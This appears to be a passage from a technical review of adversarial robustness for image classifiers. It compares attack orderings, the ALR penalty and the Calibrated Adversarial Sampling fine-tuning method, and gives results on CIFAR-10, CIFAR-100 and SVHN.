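Starting with ℓ∞ instead of ℓ2 helped more than ALR did on every dataset. With sampled attacks and no penalty, this order raised final union accuracy by 7.8 points on CIFAR-10, 14.2 on ImageNette and 5.3 on CIFAR-100. The two sequences also end with different attacks, so the first attack may not explain the whole difference. Dai and colleagues leave open how a defender who knows several attacks should choose which to train against first.

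Of the three fine-tuning methods in the table, the worst-attack rule gave the highest union accuracy in five of the six sequences. On CIFAR-10 with ℓ∞ first, it beat training from scratch by four points. This rule is probably the right choice for a defender who cares most about union accuracy and can accept slower updates.

### The defender must know how the attack works

All these experiments assume that the defender notices the new attack and can generate it. This is realistic if researchers publish the attack or the defender's security team finds it. The defender can then apply the attack to labelled training images and compute ALR from the clean and altered versions.

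A defender may instead see only the altered inputs that an attacker sends. In *Position* (2024), Dai and colleagues treat this as a separate and harder problem. The defender has neither the correct labels nor the clean originals, so they cannot compute the adversarial loss or the distance that ALR penalises. They may also have only a few examples, and an attacker who knows that the network learns from its inputs could send misleading inputs to damage it. The 2025 procedure would need a monitoring system that detects new attacks and works out how to reproduce them. Until the defender knows how to reproduce a new attack, the network has only the robustness that carried over from earlier training.

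### Choosing attacks by their effect

Calibrated Adversarial Sampling (CAS) changes how often fine-tuning uses each attack, rather than adding a penalty. *Generalizing Robustness from $\ell_p$ to Unforeseen Attack via Calibrated Adversarial Sampling* (2025) introduced the method, which tests the network's robustness, runs a short warm-up, and then fine-tunes with changing attack probabilities. The later *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* treats the choice of attack as a bandit problem, like that of a gambler learning which slot machines pay best while playing them.

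Sampling by error favours the attacks that the network resists worst, even if training on them achieves little or harms robustness to others. CAS gives each attack v a reward R_v with two parts. One measures how quickly the logarithm of the attack's own loss has been falling over its recent uses. The other estimates its effect on every other attack k:

$$\sum_{k\ne v} w_k\,\frac{n_{v,k}}{\sum_j n_{j,k}}\,\log\frac{L_k^{\text{previous}}}{L_k^{\text{current}}}$$

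The two losses come from the last two times training used attack k, n_{v,k} is the number of times v was used between them, and w_k is the importance the trainer assigns to k. Suppose the loss under a blur attack falls from 2.0 to 1.6, and three of the ten updates in between used Gabor. The logarithm of 2.0/1.6 is 0.22, so Gabor receives 30% of that, or 0.07, multiplied by blur's weight w_k. This estimate is rough because it credits every update equally, but it requires no extra attacks.

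The probability of choosing v is then proportional to

$$w_v\left[\exp(\alpha R_v)+\sqrt{\frac{2\log\sum_j N_j}{N_v}}\right]$$

where N_v is the number of times training has used v. The square root favours rarely used attacks, so that their rewards do not go out of date. The experiments set α to 10.

PreActResNet-18 networks that were already robust to one norm were fine-tuned on 21 attacks for ten epochs. The table gives clean accuracy and a weighted average of robust accuracy over the 21 attacks. On the two CIFAR datasets, each of the three norm-ball attacks has six times the weight of each other attack. On SVHN, the higher weight goes to snow, blur and fog. PCGrad computes a gradient for every attack at every step and removes the parts that conflict.

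| Fine-tuning | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 robust | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 robust | SVHN clean | SVHN robust | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.90 | 33.51 | 48.00 | 16.61 | 80.40 | 40.20 | 0 |
| Random attack | 84.62 | 51.41 | 57.92 | 27.53 | 93.32 | 55.91 | 2,387 |
| Sampled by error | 83.56 | 51.50 | 57.40 | 27.62 | 92.06 | 56.32 | 2,391 |
| PCGrad | 84.44 | 52.07 | 57.86 | 28.14 | 93.22 | 57.58 | 47,824 |
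| CAS | 85.26 | 51.79 | 58.54 | 27.99 | 93.86 | 57.76 | 2,408 |

CAS comes within 0.3 points of PCGrad's robust accuracy on every dataset, in about a twentieth of the time. Its advantage over sampling by error is 0.3 to 0.4 points on the CIFAR datasets, which is no more than the variation between runs, and 1.4 points on SVHN. Robust accuracy on SVHN fell by two points when the reward left out effects on other attacks. The gains in clean accuracy, between 1.1 and 1.8 points, are more consistent. Some of these gains may come from CAS's loss function, which gives clean images a weight of one ninth.

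On *MultiRobustBench*, CAS had a higher average score than Jin and Rinard's method (61.87 against 58.74) but scored slightly below three other defences. One of these, Madaan and colleagues' generated-noise method, scored 63.54 against 61.05 but used about twelve times as much computation.

CAS and continual robust training have not been tested in the same way. The main CAS experiments add all the new attacks at once and test only on attacks used in fine-tuning, so they don't measure transfer to unseen attacks or forgetting over a sequence of updates. The methods could also be combined by using CAS to choose the attack for each batch and adding ALR for that attack.
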